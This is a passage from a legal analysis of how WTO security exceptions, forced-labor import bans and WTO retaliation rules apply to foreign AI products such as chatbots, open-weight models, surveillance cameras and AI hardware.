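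In other respects this panel was more generous. It accepted that an emergency need not involve military interests, and that the crisis could begin outside the territory of the state invoking the exception and outside its bilateral relations. A war between two countries might be an emergency for a third. The panel would examine only how badly relations had suffered, not who was right about the underlying events.

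The United States still lost. The panel accepted that the United States and other members were "highly concerned" about human rights in Hong Kong, according to a passage quoted in the South China Morning Post, but found that the situation was not as grave as the exception requires. Hong Kong had pointed out that its trade with the United States continued much as before, and that American customs still charged duties on its goods as products of Hong Kong. The EU had told the panel that there were significant signs of an emergency. An American spokesperson said the label would stay, according to Semafor. The United States appealed both the steel and the Hong Kong rulings to an Appellate Body that could not hear them, so *Russia–Traffic in Transit* remains the only one of these rulings that the WTO has adopted.

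*Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies*, published a year before the Hong Kong ruling, expected the opposite result. Its example was the European Parliament's call for export controls against China and Hong Kong. Drawing on the Russian case, the chapter reasoned that the dispute over Hong Kong was probably serious enough because it involved worldwide controversy among trading powers, and that it gave rise to public order interests because it concerned fundamental rights.

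The first step relied on signs such as international attention, duration and sanctions. Most of these were present in Hong Kong, but the panel looked at how close governments were to breaking off relations. In the second step, the chapter moved too quickly from disorder in Hong Kong to the public order of the country imposing the sanction, which is the interest the panel in the Russia case was concerned with. The Hong Kong panel relaxed that requirement, but its higher threshold for an emergency hurts a human rights defence more than the relaxation helps. The EU's submission shows that the chapter's view was defensible, and a later panel is free to return to it. Until one does, a government that bans a minority-tracking camera to protest against persecution abroad should not count on the emergency clause while it maintains normal relations with the maker's country.

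### American proposals for a binding interpretation

After panels rejected these arguments, the United States asked WTO members to settle the matter themselves. The WTO's founding agreement allows members to adopt an authoritative interpretation of its treaties by a three-quarters majority.

The Biden administration proposed an interpretation of the WTO security exceptions in December 2024. Each state would judge its own security measures, and a country that lost trade could seek a "rebalancing" through a complaint that does not require a breach. The Trump administration returned to the idea in March 2026, shortly before the ministerial conference in Yaoundé. According to IELP Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions*, the new text would let each member decide whether its action was necessary and whether one of the listed circumstances existed.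 A panel would only record that the member had invoked the exception. The interpretation would cover goods, services and intellectual property.

The administration's best argument is the practical one that no government will withdraw a measure it considers vital to its security when three panellists in Geneva disagree, so litigation produces bad feeling and no compliance. The steel and Hong Kong cases support this, at least for the United States.

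One reply, on IELP Blog, asks whether the Trump administration still accepts the complaint that the Biden administration offered as a remedy for the injured country, and whether it still supports the guidelines proposed with it. The 2026 text that the reply quotes does not mention them.

Another reply is that other countries would use the exception too. Van den Bossche, a former chair of the Appellate Body, and Akpofure cite a 2006 letter in which Democratic members of the US House of Representatives asked what would stop other countries from blocking American exports with a self-defined exception. Their answer is "not much". American AI companies sell in many countries, so they have a good deal to lose from a rule under which any government could exclude them just by declaring that the exception applies. The Russian panel made the underlying legal point when it refused to let a member's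 obligations depend on "a mere expression of the unilateral will of that Member".

Opponents could also object that the proposal changes the text instead of clarifying it, since panels have consistently held that the listed circumstances are reviewable. The members may not use an interpretation to get around the stricter rules for amending a treaty. Even if this objection failed, a single opponent could block the proposal, because the members usually act by consensus.

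### Spying by a hostile state

Espionage by a rival is the strongest security ground for excluding an AI system, but the emergency clause doesn't mention espionage. Whether the clause applies depends on the state of relations with the rival at the time of the ban.

Suppose that the company behind the chatbot in Case B is Russian and the importing state is Ukraine. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an obvious interest in keeping its citizens' conversations from the enemy, and a ban plausibly serves that interest. Ukraine alone judges whether the ban is necessary, so it doesn't have to test the chatbot, hear the company or consider a milder measure. Since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, many other European states could probably make the same case. The United States probably could too, for its ban on Kaspersky's antivirus software and for the part of its connected-car rule that covers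 Russia.

The Chinese half of that rule is harder to defend. The United States and China spy on each other, but they also keep embassies and trade heavily. The Hong Kong panel found that one of their most bitter disputes fell short of an emergency. The United States would have to point to something graver, such as preparations for war over Taiwan or Chinese intrusions into American power and water systems. It would have a better chance under the Russian panel's definition, which includes "latent armed conflict" and "heightened tension", than under the Hong Kong panel's, which requires at least a near-breakdown in relations.

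The government's own conduct could count against it. The Commerce Department conceded that many of the risks behind the car rule were forward-looking, but the treaty requires an emergency at the time of the action. The government also held back from blacklisting DeepSeek to avoid friction with Beijing, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that relations have almost broken down. A presidential declaration of a national emergency would not help much, because under the existing rulings the panel decides for itself whether an emergency exists.

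India has a better case for some of its bans on Chinese apps. In June 2020, 20 Indian soldiers died in a clash with Chinese troops on the disputed Himalayan border. Two weeks later India banned 59 Chinese apps, including TikTok, citing its sovereignty and security. Deadly fighting between two nuclear powers looks much more like an emergency than the Hong Kong dispute did. It is less clear how long the exception lasts. The panel in the Russian case checked only whether each measure began during the emergency, and no panel has decided whether a government must lift a ban once relations recover. The GATS requires governments to report when security measures end, which suggests that its drafters expected them to be temporary.

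### Unsafe models and the loss of control

Suppose that the open-weight model in Case C comes from a friendly country. It readily explains how to make a pathogen, and the developer's government has done nothing about it. The model may be more dangerous than any Russian chatbot, but the two governments are on good terms, so there is no emergency in their relations. The Hong Kong panel stressed that the emergency must be *in* international relations, so an emergency of another kind doesn't qualify.

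The same is true of a general fear that developers will lose control of advanced AI. A danger that all states share does not by itself set them against one another, even if a government sincerely believes that it threatens everyone on Earth. An epidemic, for example, can be a worldwide emergency without causing a dispute between any two governments. This part of the exception therefore makes it easier to exclude a mildly suspicious product from an enemy than a very dangerous one from an ally.

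The security exception could apply if the danger led to a confrontation between states, for example if one threatened to attack another's data centres or refused to shut down a system that was already disrupting foreign networks. The Hong Kong panel considered how serious the rupture in relations was, not what caused it, so a conflict over AI could qualify as well as one over territory. Without such a confrontation, a government worried about an ally's model should use the health exception or a safety test that applies to every developer.

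### Is general-purpose AI a military supply?

The military category, (b)(ii), is especially useful to governments because it applies in peacetime. No panel has interpreted it. *The Unsettled Governance of the Dual-Use Items under Article XXI(b)(ii) GATT* (Svetlicinii and Su, 2024) gives the fullest reading, focusing on export controls over dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

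Svetlicinii and Su divide the clause in two, with the first half covering "arms, ammunition and implements of war". A 1925 arms trade convention that never entered into force used the same phrase for things designed and intended exclusively for warfare. They conclude that items must serve combat, which excludes boots and medicine even if an army buys them. Software that steers an attack drone would qualify. A general-purpose chatbot that can also write attack code probably would not, although a model trained specifically to break into military networks might.

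The second half covers other goods, but only if they are traded to supply a military establishment. Under what Svetlicinii and Su call the purpose test, the government must show that the particular trade serves this purpose and that it had information showing this when it acted. Showing that an army could use the product isn't enough. "Military establishment" is probably a broad term. In 1947, American law used "National Military Establishment" for a new organisation that included a research and development board as well as the armed services.

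The American drafters of the security exception wanted to be able to keep supplies from a possible enemy and to conserve materials that were scarce in wartime. These aims fit an export control much better than an import ban. The United States makes a similar argument for its restrictions on sending advanced chips to China. China challenged those restrictions at the WTO in December 2022, but the dispute has not reached a panel. Jaffe (2026), in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, considers the American defence under Article XXI "a surprisingly close call".

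A civilian's subscription to a foreign chatbot does not directly supply any army. To ban the chatbot under (b)(ii), a government would have to argue that the trade *indirectly* supplies the armed forces of the developer's home country, through the developer's profits or its users' data. This argument has some basis in China's case, because the country's policy of "military–civil fusion" encourages private companies to supply the army. But nearly every company pays taxes that help to fund an army somewhere, so an argument based on profits alone would apply to almost any trade. An argument based on data would be stronger if the government could show that the developer hands over users' conversations under a military contract.

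The clause also does not mention human rights. Governments increasingly describe technology as dual-use because it can be used for repression or disinformation, and the EU's export rules cover surveillance tools for this reason. Svetlicinii and Su note that some people classify ChatGPT as dual-use because it can mass-produce fake news. These concerns do not help a government rely on (b)(ii). The camera in Case A normally serves a police force, which is not a military establishment unless it is organised as part of the army.

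The purpose test is weakest on proof, because a government can rely on paragraph (a) to keep its intelligence secret and panels already give it wide discretion over its security interests. Svetlicinii and Su worry that an opportunistic government could combine this secrecy and discretion to restrict ordinary civilian trade. A panel could demand a fuller explanation the more civilian the product looks, much as the panel in the Russian case did when an emergency was unusual.

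### Security and the TBT Agreement

A safety or security standard for AI products may also have to comply with the TBT Agreement, which has no security exception. Whether a government can use GATT Article XXI to justify a breach of that agreement is undecided. Van den Bossche and Akpofure think the Appellate Body's rulings on the general exceptions suggest that it cannot. Under those rulings, a member can generally use a GATT exception outside the GATT only where the other text links to the GATT. The panel in the Russian case found such a link, so it allowed Russia to use Article XXI for promises in its accession agreement.

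A defending government could cite the TBT Agreement's preamble, which recognises that no country should be prevented from protecting its essential security interests. But a preamble guides interpretation and does not normally excuse a breach. The operative articles treat security as a legitimate objective and as a reason to skip the usual notice period, which suggests that the drafters considered the subject and chose narrower provisions.

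The question nearly came up in the Hong Kong case. According to the European Commission, Hong Kong invoked Article 2.1 of the TBT Agreement, and a labelling rule can be a technical regulation. The panel had already found a breach of the GATT and declined to rule on the TBT claim. If the United States had shown an emergency, the panel might have had to decide whether the label could be lawful under the GATT but unlawful under the TBT Agreement.

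For AI, the gap mainly affects technical standards. If a state at war required every car to use navigation software that meets a standard only its allies' products satisfy, Article XXI would excuse the breach of the GATT. The state would still have to defend the standard under the TBT Agreement as even-handed and no stricter than necessary. Oddly, a plain ban on cars from the enemy would be cruder but easier to defend, since it sets no product characteristics and so probably falls outside the TBT Agreement.

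### Human rights and the UN Charter

*Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies* argues that paragraph (c) could also justify a ban based on human rights. The paragraph covers action "in pursuance of" a member's UN Charter obligations for the maintenance of international peace and security, and the chapter argues that protecting fundamental rights is such an obligation. Article 55 of the Charter links respect for human rights with peaceful relations among nations, and the preamble of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights refers to states' obligation under the Charter to promote those rights. The chapter adds that "in pursuance of" requires only an attempt to achieve something, a much weaker link than "necessary".

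If this were right, a government could ban the ethnic-tracking camera without an emergency and without having to pass a necessity test or satisfy the chapeau. The main reason to doubt it is that almost any trade restriction with a human rights motive would then qualify, and the limits in the rest of Article XXI and in the general exceptions would lose much of their purpose.

The text of the Charter is also less helpful than the chapter suggests. Article 55 lists what the United Nations shall promote. In Article 56, members pledge to take joint and separate action to that end in cooperation with the organisation, but the pledge doesn't require them to stop importing cameras. The Hong Kong panel discussed paragraph (c) as background to its reading of "emergency". It connected the paragraph with the Security Council's powers over threats to the peace, and contrasted measures that flow from Charter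 obligations with measures that a state chooses for itself. A ban on a camera that no UN body has condemned is a measure of the second kind.

The panel did not have to decide what paragraph (c) means, and no other panel has decided it either, so a government could still argue for the chapter's reading. The safe use of the paragraph is to carry out a binding Security Council decision. A General Assembly resolution on AI would not ordinarily be enough, because it would recommend action without requiring it. Any of the five permanent members, including the United States and China, could veto a Security Council decision against its own developers.

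## Forced-labor import bans

A forced-labor import ban excludes goods because of how they were made, regardless of what they do or how safe they are. The United States has the oldest and most heavily enforced ban, the EU will apply its own from December 2027, and about a dozen other governments adopted one in 2026 under American pressure. These laws can already stop AI hardware, but lawmakers wrote them with physical goods in mind, and most of them probably don't cover a model delivered as a file or a service.

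### Section 307 and the Uyghur Act

Section 307 of the Tariff Act of 1930, the statute that also contains the patent provision in *ClearCorrect*, bars imports of foreign goods made "wholly or in part" by convict or forced labor. Forced labor means work that a person does involuntarily under threat of a penalty.

Anyone who suspects forced labor can report it to US Customs and Border Protection (CBP). If the information "reasonably but not conclusively indicates" a violation, CBP issues an order to hold the goods at the port. The importer then has three months to show that it made "every reasonable effort" to find out who made the goods and their components, and under what conditions. The importer can also send the goods elsewhere. Otherwise CBP may treat them as abandoned and destroy them. If CBP decides the evidence is conclusive, it can publish a formal finding and seize later shipments.

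For most of its history, Section 307 had little effect because it exempted goods that American producers could not supply in sufficient quantity. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 307 and Imports Produced by Forced Labor* (2026), U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) stopped no products under it between 2000 and 2015. Congress then removed the exemption, and CBP has since blocked more products than were blocked in the previous 85 years. In January 2026 it was enforcing 55 detention orders and eight findings.

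CBP can act on modest evidence, but it has to explain its findings. In September 2025 the US Court of International Trade set aside CBP's forced-labor finding against Kingtom, an aluminium company in the Dominican Republic. The public record contained only conclusory statements and cited no specific evidence, according to Crowell & Moring's *CIT Vacates CBP Forced Labor Finding Against Aluminum Importer* (2025).

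The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act of 2021 goes further by reversing the burden of proof. Customs officers must presume that forced labor went into any goods from Xinjiang, the region of western China where the government has detained Uyghurs and other minorities and placed them in work programs. The same presumption applies to goods from listed companies, wherever their factories are. An importer can overcome the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that no forced labor was used, or avoid it by showing that the goods have no link to Xinjiang or to a listed company.

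By March 2026 CBP had detained about 42,000 shipments worth $3.9 billion under the act, and the list had grown from 20 companies to nearly 150. The detention totals include some goods that were later released. Members of Congress complained in December 2025 that enforcement had declined during the year.

### The European regulation

The EU Forced Labour Regulation will apply from 14 December 2027. It bans companies from selling in the EU, or exporting from it, any product made with forced labor, including products made in Europe. Authorities must prove the violation with "credible evidence", although a company's refusal to cooperate can count against it. The European Commission investigates suspected forced labor outside the EU, and national authorities investigate cases inside it.

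A decision against a product binds every business that sells it. Sellers must withdraw the product and usually dispose of it. According to Linklaters' *EU Forced Labour Regulation* (2026), a company pays a penalty only if it disobeys such a decision. If a product belongs to a strategically important supply chain, the authorities may order the company to withhold it temporarily instead of disposing of it.

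In June 2026 the Commission published non-binding guidelines. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that they define "product" broadly, including minerals, crops and manufactured goods, but exclude services, even those tied to a product, such as transport and warehousing. The guidelines also describe on-site audits as "deeply compromised" where a state imposes the forced labor, so investigators may have to rely on circumstantial evidence. The Commission must give companies a database of risky regions and products. It was legally due on 14 June 2026 but was still missing in July, according to Van Bael & Bellis' *European Commission publishes Forced Labour Single Portal and guidelines* (2026).

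### The tariffs of July 2026

The Trump administration has also tried to make other countries adopt such bans. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the US Trade Representative impose tariffs on a country whose practices are unreasonable and burden American commerce. On 23 July 2026 the Trade Representative used it against 60 economies, which supply 99.4 percent of American imports, for failing to ban forced-labor goods or to enforce a ban. The tariff is 10 percent on goods from economies that have a ban or have promised one, and 12.5 percent on goods from the others.

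The tariffs took effect on 24 July, the day a temporary global tariff expired. President Trump had introduced that tariff after the Supreme Court struck down the IEEPA tariffs in February, so critics see the forced-labor tariffs as a replacement for it. The exemptions support the critics' view. In *A Global Forced Labor Import Regime Is Emerging*, a commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS, the forced-labor researcher Laura Murphy points out that the tariffs exempt coffee and many critical minerals, which are known products of forced labor.

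The threat changed laws abroad. Before the investigation, only Canada, Mexico and the EU had comparable bans, according to an International Labour Organization (ILO) count in the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 Investigation*. By the end of July, CSIS listed new bans in India, Indonesia, Pakistan, Taiwan, Vietnam and several smaller economies. Norway had promised to adopt the EU's regulation, while Australia and Japan seemed less willing. Taiwan's ban could matter most for AI, because Taiwanese companies make many of the world's AI servers and the ban would apply to server parts entering Taiwan.

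Murphy favours such bans but worries that governments drafted these in a hurry to please Washington, without consulting workers. She also notes that the United States has set out no transparent way for a country to get its tariff reduced. Vietnam seems to be an example, since CSIS lists it among the countries that adopted a ban, but its goods still faced a 12.5 percent tariff on 25 November, according to the law firm Wiley's *Tariff Tracker* (2026).

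The tariffs remain in force while the Court of International Trade considers a challenge by a spice importer, Burlap & Barrel, and a watch dealer, Collective Horology. The court heard arguments on 30 September and had announced no ruling by early December. Section 301 treats a "persistent pattern of conduct" that permits forced labor as unreasonable, but the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Section 301 Tariffs to Address Forced Labor* (2026) finds it uncertain whether a country permits forced labor by failing to block goods made with it elsewhere. The importers also say that USTR's report does not meet the statute's requirements. If they win, the foreign bans will stay in place unless those governments repeal them.

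### Minerals, chips and servers

The bans apply to the parts of an AI system roughly as follows:

| Part of the system | American bans | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Minerals and polysilicon | Covered | Covered |
| Chips, servers, cameras and cars | Covered if any input is tainted | Covered, but a small tainted share lowers the priority |
| Built-in software trained on coerced data labeling | Arguable | Arguable |
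| Downloaded model | Probably not covered | Unsettled |
| Chatbot served from abroad | Not covered | Not covered |

Polysilicon, the purified silicon in solar panels and chips, is a priority sector under the Uyghur Act. Xinjiang made nearly half of the world's solar-grade polysilicon in 2020. Chipmakers need a much purer grade, most of which comes from Germany, Japan and the United States, so the act affects the solar panels that power a data centre more than the processors inside it. Metals are probably a bigger risk for chips and servers. Every server contains copper wiring, and in June 2026 CBP ordered the detention of copper and copper products made in Serbia. A bill in Congress would presume that any cobalt refined in China involves forced labor in Congolese mines.

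From 4 December 2026, a separate American measure, imposed on national security grounds, requires importers to document that polysilicon will sell for at least $21 a kilogram. This price floor removes the advantage that a producer gets from unpaid work, but it applies regardless of labor conditions, so polysilicon from a factory with well-paid workers must meet it too.

Section 307 covers goods made "in part" with forced labor and sets no minimum share, so one component made that way can in principle hold up an expensive server. Customs officers can act only if they know about the component, which makes orders against named manufacturers more practical. In 2020 CBP ordered the detention of computer parts from Hefei Bitland, a Chinese laptop maker. The government later added Ninestar, a Chinese maker of laser printers, to the Uyghur Act's list. Ninestar sued, and in February 2024 Judge Katzmann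 of the Court of International Trade refused to suspend the listing while the case continued. Listing an AI hardware company would stop its products without any investigation of individual shipments.

The European authorities are likely to be more selective. They must consider the quantity of the product on the market and the share of the product that the tainted part makes up, so a server with a few grams of suspect copper would be a low priority. A finding against the copper itself would still oblige companies to stop selling it.

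### Made by forced laborers or used to police them

Forced-labor import bans depend on who made a product and its parts, not on what the product does. Many people would most like such a law to stop the camera in Case A, which tracks an ethnic minority, but Section 307 lets it in if free workers assembled it from components made without forced labor. This is true even if police use the same model to keep Uyghur workers inside a factory. Section 307 does bar a harmless doorbell camera if forced laborers soldered it.

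The Uyghur Act's list likewise covers companies that recruit, move or employ forced laborers or trade in what they make. O-Film, which made camera modules for phones, was on the first list in 2022 for allegedly helping to transfer workers out of Xinjiang. A company that only sells surveillance software to the Xinjiang police does not meet the grounds for listing.

According to Baker McKenzie (2026), the European Commission's guidelines list surveillance and detention among the signs of state-imposed forced labor. Face-recognition cameras at a factory gate could help prove that the factory's shoes were made with forced labor, but this would not make the cameras themselves a banned product. A government that wants to exclude the cameras for what they do needs a rule about use, such as the EU's prohibition on inferring race from biometric data, and has to defend that rule separately.

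### Coerced data labeling

Developers pay large numbers of people to label images, transcribe speech and rate a model's answers. This work needs only a computer, so a debt-bonded worker, a detainee or a prisoner could do it anywhere. Low pay alone does not make the work forced. The guidelines' indicators of forced labor include debt bondage, withheld wages, confiscated identity documents and threats. A contractor that kept labelers' passports until they had repaid a recruitment fee would probably meet the definition.

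Prison labeling already exists in a mild form. The Finnish start-up Metroc has paid prisoners about €1.54 an hour to label text for its construction search tool, and the prisoners volunteered. American and European law treat such cases differently:

- Section 307 names convict labor separately from forced labor, so CBP could argue that the prisoners' consent is irrelevant.
- The EU regulation excludes work that results from a criminal conviction, as Chambers' *From Guidance to Enforcement* confirms.

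The European regulation takes its definition of forced labor from the ILO's 1930 convention, which excludes convict work only if a public authority supervises it and does not hire the prisoner out to a private company. The ILO's experts accept private work if prisoners freely consent and conditions resemble ordinary employment. The Finnish project might pass that test, but a prison that compelled inmates to label data for a private AI company would not. The exclusion does not cover people held in camps without a conviction.

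Suppose detainees labeled the street scenes used to train the driving software in Case D to recognise pedestrians. The car is plainly an import, and its software is part of it. The case for a ban is that producing the software required this labeling, so the car is partly a product of forced labor. Customs valuation rules already count some foreign design and development work as part of a good's value. The European definition also covers any working or processing related to a product, at any stage of its supply chain.

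The carmaker would reply that the labels never entered the car, and that detainees who label training images contribute less directly to a product than workers who sew a shirt. The argument for a ban seems stronger, because a developer buys labels to improve the software it sells. But that argument is untested, and CBP's orders have concerned physical inputs such as cotton and metals.

Proof would be difficult, since nobody can tell from a model's weights who labeled its data. The American and European procedures could produce opposite results. If CBP had a credible report from former detainees, it could hold the cars while the importer tried to trace labels bought through several layers of contractors, and the importer might well fail. Under the EU regulation, the same uncertainty would favor the company as long as it cooperated.

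### Whether a model is merchandise

The open-weight model in Case C involves no physical product for CBP to stop. Section 307 covers "goods, wares, articles, and merchandise", and the Tariff Act defines merchandise as "goods, wares, and chattels of every description". A chattel is ordinarily a movable thing. The court's reasons in *ClearCorrect* for limiting "articles" to material things largely apply here too, and the American tariff schedule states that telecommunications transmissions are not goods subject to it. CBP could argue that "of every description" is broad enough to include a model, but it would probably lose.

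The EU regulation is easier to read as covering software, because it defines a product as any item that can be valued in money and can be the subject of commercial transactions, and does not require the item to be tangible. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about sales agents, that supplying downloaded software under a permanent licence can be a sale of goods. A company could argue that the regulation's phrase "extracted, harvested, produced or manufactured" implies physical goods. In 2024, the same year as the regulation, the EU adopted a product liability law that expressly includes software, so lawmakers knew how to include it when they wanted to. The summaries of the Commission's guidelines by Linklaters and by Slaughter and May do not mention software. A company that distributes a model as a file therefore faces some risk in Europe, while the provider of a hosted chatbot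 can rely on the exclusion of services.

To cover models, a legislature would first have to amend the definition to include digital files and services supplied from abroad, and state that labeling data and rating answers count as production. Enforcement would have to move from ports to hosting companies, app stores and business customers, as in the proposals for banning Chinese open-weight models. Developers would also need to keep records of their labeling contractors for investigators to examine.

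The hardest choice is what to require after a violation. For physical goods, CBP can lift an order once a company reforms, and it has done so for 16 companies since 2018, according to CSIS. CBP also reports that companies have paid workers $85 million in withheld wages and recruitment fees. Shirts made after the reform no longer involve forced labor, but a model trained on coerced labels still depends on them, as do the models derived from it. The law could require the developer to retrain the model, which may cost far more than the labels did, or accept compensation to the workers instead. Compensation would do more for the workers, but a rich developer might come to treat it as an acceptable cost of using forced labor.

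### Forced labor under WTO rules

Most forced-labor bans need an exception to comply with the GATT. Section 307 applies only to imports, so it conflicts with Article XI, and the Uyghur Act's presumption singles out one WTO member's goods. The EU regulation also covers European products and can qualify as an internal rule. But it treats products differently based on how they were made, even if they are otherwise identical, so it may also need an exception if it burdens imports more than European products.

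A government defending a forced-labor import ban would most obviously invoke Article XX(e) of the GATT, which covers measures "relating to the products of prison labour". It would not have to show that the ban is necessary, but it would still have to satisfy the chapeau. No panel has interpreted the exception. It would fit a ban on cameras assembled by prisoners, and perhaps a ban on cars whose software was trained on data labeled by prisoners. But it mentions only prison labor, and it would not help defend a ban on a chatbot supplied as a service, because the GATS has no equivalent.

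The United States could argue for a wider reading. In *US–Shrimp* the Appellate Body read "exhaustible natural resources" in light of modern concerns to include living turtles. By analogy, "prison" might include a detention camp whose inmates have never seen a judge. It would be much harder to extend the word to workers whom officials moved to an ordinary factory, as happened to many people the Uyghur Act concerns. The governments that drafted the GATT also chose the narrower term even though the ILO's convention on forced labor was already 17 years old.

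Public morals is the main defence for bans on goods made with other forced labor. The panel in the tax-credit dispute has already accepted forced labor as a moral concern, and a ban on the goods matches that concern far better than a steel bonus did. A complainant could cite the history of Section 307 against the defence. Congress passed it in 1930 largely to protect American workers from competition, and made an exception for the coffee and rubber that consumers wanted. Congress later removed that exception out of concern for human rights, which should help the defence.

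The Uyghur Act's presumption is harder to defend at the necessity step. China would propose inspecting factories and admitting goods that pass. The United States could reply that workers under state surveillance can't speak freely to an auditor, which the Commission's guidelines now also recognise. Like the EU in the seal dispute, the United States should define its aim as not buying the goods in question, here those made with forced labour. CSIS concedes that import bans typically don't change conditions where the state imposes forced labour, though solar, clothing and car companies have moved to other suppliers.

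The United States would have to show under the chapeau that it treats comparable abuses alike. It applies a similar presumption to goods made by North Korean workers and blocks cotton from Turkmenistan, where the state forces people to pick it. Its own prison labor weakens its case, since federal agencies buy prison-made goods and American companies may sell crops that prisoners harvested. The EU has a stronger defense because its ban also covers European goods and requires investigators to prove that forced labor was used.

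The July tariffs would be the hardest to defend. They apply even to goods made without forced labor if the exporting country lacks an import ban that satisfies the US government. The Appellate Body objected to a similar approach in *US–Shrimp*. The exemptions for coffee and minerals would also make it harder to justify the tariffs as moral disapproval of forced labor.

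## Retaliation and legal remedies

A government whose AI companies lose a foreign market can retaliate in two ways. In authorised retaliation, it suspends trade commitments with the WTO's permission, after a ruling and up to an amount that arbitrators can review. In self-help, it retaliates on its own judgement. Article 23 of the WTO's dispute rules forbids self-help against breaches of WTO agreements, because members promised to bring a case first. The largest economies now mostly use self-help anyway in their technology disputes with each other.

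A state needs no permission for unfriendly responses that break none of its international commitments, which international lawyers call retorsion. It may refuse visas, cancel a research partnership or, if it has made no commitments on government procurement, tell its ministries to stop using the other side's software.

### The authorised route

After WTO members adopt a panel report, the process runs as follows:

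1. The losing government gets a "reasonable period" to comply, normally no more than 15 months. An arbitrator sets the period if the two sides can't agree.
2. If the two sides disagree about whether it has complied, a panel decides, usually the original one.
3. The loser may offer compensation, typically lower barriers on other products, but nobody can force it to.
4. The winner may ask to suspend promises of its own, such as its tariff ceilings. If the loser objects to the amount, arbitrators check that it equals the trade the winner is losing.
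5. Members grant permission unless all of them oppose it. The right to retaliate lasts until the loser complies.

A government that wins a WTO dispute should retaliate first in the sector where the breach occurred, then in other sectors under the same agreement. It may retaliate under another agreement only if those options are not "practicable or effective" and the circumstances are serious enough. The amount of retaliation covers losses that continue after the deadline to comply, and none of it goes to the company that lost the market. As USTR stressed after the award in *US–Gambling*, the WTO does not impose fines.

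### What Antigua won

The United States had until 3 April 2006 to comply with the gambling ruling. A panel found in 2007 that it had not, and Antigua asked to suspend obligations worth $3.443 billion a year, more than three times the size of its economy. The United States put the damage at $500,000, according to the Taipei Times (2007).

The WTO arbitrators had to imagine how the United States would have complied. Antigua assumed that its companies would have gained access to the whole American market for remote betting. The United States assumed access only to betting on horse races, because that was where the Appellate Body had found discrimination. Two of the three arbitrators took the American scenario. They asked only which outcome was reasonable, not which was most likely, and they thought Antigua could not ignore the Appellate Body's finding that the laws were necessary to protect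 public morals. The third disagreed, because a defence that fails the chapeau fails as a whole. The majority's scenario led to an award of $21 million a year, about 0.6 percent of the claim.

Under the same reasoning, a country that wins a case against an AI ban could gain very little. Suppose a state blocks foreign chatbots for good privacy reasons and loses only because it exempted a local medical chatbot. Arbitrators might count only lost foreign sales of medical chatbots. The state could also comply by banning the local chatbot. In the gambling case, both sides seemed to accept that a ban on all remote betting would have counted as compliance, though such a ban would have gained Antigua nothing.

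Antigua did better on the form of retaliation. It bought about $102 million of services a year from the United States, so in principle it could have retaliated entirely in services. But cutting off American telecoms, transport or insurance would have raised costs for Antiguans and barely affected the United States. The arbitrators therefore let Antigua suspend American intellectual property rights instead.

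WTO members formally authorized Antigua to retaliate against the United States on 28 January 2013, ten years after Antigua first complained. The United States described Antigua's plan as piracy, and Antigua replied that the WTO had authorized it (Intellectual Property Watch, 2013). Antigua had not used the permission by June 2014 (Intellectual Property Watch, 2014). Palmedo writes that the United States neither changed its law nor paid compensation, and that Antigua puts its total losses at more than $250 million, roughly a quarter of its annual output.

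Another problem with suspending copyright to punish an AI exporter is that local companies still wouldn't have a copy of a closed model, because its weights stay on the developer's servers. Films and ordinary software are easier targets, but targeting them would shift the cost to companies that had nothing to do with the dispute.

ASIL's *The WTO Gambling Dispute* explains that the United States also decided to withdraw its gambling commitment under Article XXI of the GATS. That article governs changes to a member's services schedule and is unrelated to the security exception in Article XXI of the GATT. A state that finds that its old commitment on data processing covers chatbots could also withdraw it, though it would have to negotiate compensation with the members that lose out.

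### Appeals into the void

Antigua could complete the retaliation process, but a losing government can now block it before it begins by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members. On 30 January 2026 the panel in the tax-credit dispute (DS623) ruled against the United States, rejecting its public morals defence and finding that the credits were prohibited subsidies. USTR (2026) responded that existing WTO rules were inadequate to deal with massive excess capacity. The United States appealed in February, so it has no deadline to comply and China cannot ask for permission to retaliate.

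The Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA) closes this gap for the governments that join it. They agree to send appeals in their disputes with one another to binding arbitration. Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026) lists 34 participants, counting the EU as one. They include China but not the United States, India, Indonesia or South Korea. In July 2025, MPIA arbitrators ruled for the EU against China in a dispute over Chinese court orders that stopped patent owners from suing abroad.

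Whether an AI ban can lead to authorised retaliation therefore depends first on who is complaining about whom:

| Exclusion measure | Complainant | Can the loser block the ruling? |
|---|---|---|
| American connected-car rule | China | Yes |
| India's bans on Chinese apps | China | Yes |
| China's chatbot registration rules | United States | Yes |
| China's chatbot registration rules | European Union | No |
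| EU exclusion of Chinese suppliers under a revised Cybersecurity Act | China | No |

The EU thus takes a larger legal risk than the United States when it excludes Chinese technology because of its origin. That may be one reason for it to prefer tests that apply to every maker.

### When the retaliation is also unlawful

In April 2018 China answered the American steel and aluminium tariffs with extra duties on 128 categories of American goods, worth about $3 billion. It argued that the American tariffs were "safeguards", temporary tariffs that protect a domestic industry from a surge of imports. A WTO member hurt by a safeguard may withdraw equivalent concessions without first winning a case. The EU, Canada, Mexico and Turkey used the same argument.

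The United States challenged the Chinese duties in DS558 and won on 16 August 2023. The WTO panel report, *China* (2023), concludes that the American tariffs were not safeguards, because the United States had adopted them under the security exception. China pointed to a memorandum in which the US defence secretary wrote that the imports did not prevent the Pentagon from obtaining the steel it needed. The panel thought this bore on whether the security claim was valid, not on which article the United States had acted under. China therefore had no right to rebalance. China's duties broke the most-favoured-nation rule and, for 123 of the 128 categories, exceeded its tariff ceilings.

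Eight months earlier, another panel had rejected the security defence for the same steel tariffs. CSIS's *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs* argues that the two rulings are consistent, because one panel decided whether the exception applied and the other only whether the United States had relied on it. Together, the rulings still favour whoever invokes security first. A government can call its ban a security measure, lose on whether the exception applies, and still deny the other side the quick right to retaliate that it would have had against a safeguard. China would lack that right if it answered an American ban on its AI models with tariffs on soybeans.

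China appealed in September 2023, as Energy Daily (2023) reported, so the United States now has a favourable ruling that it cannot enforce.

### A price for invoking security

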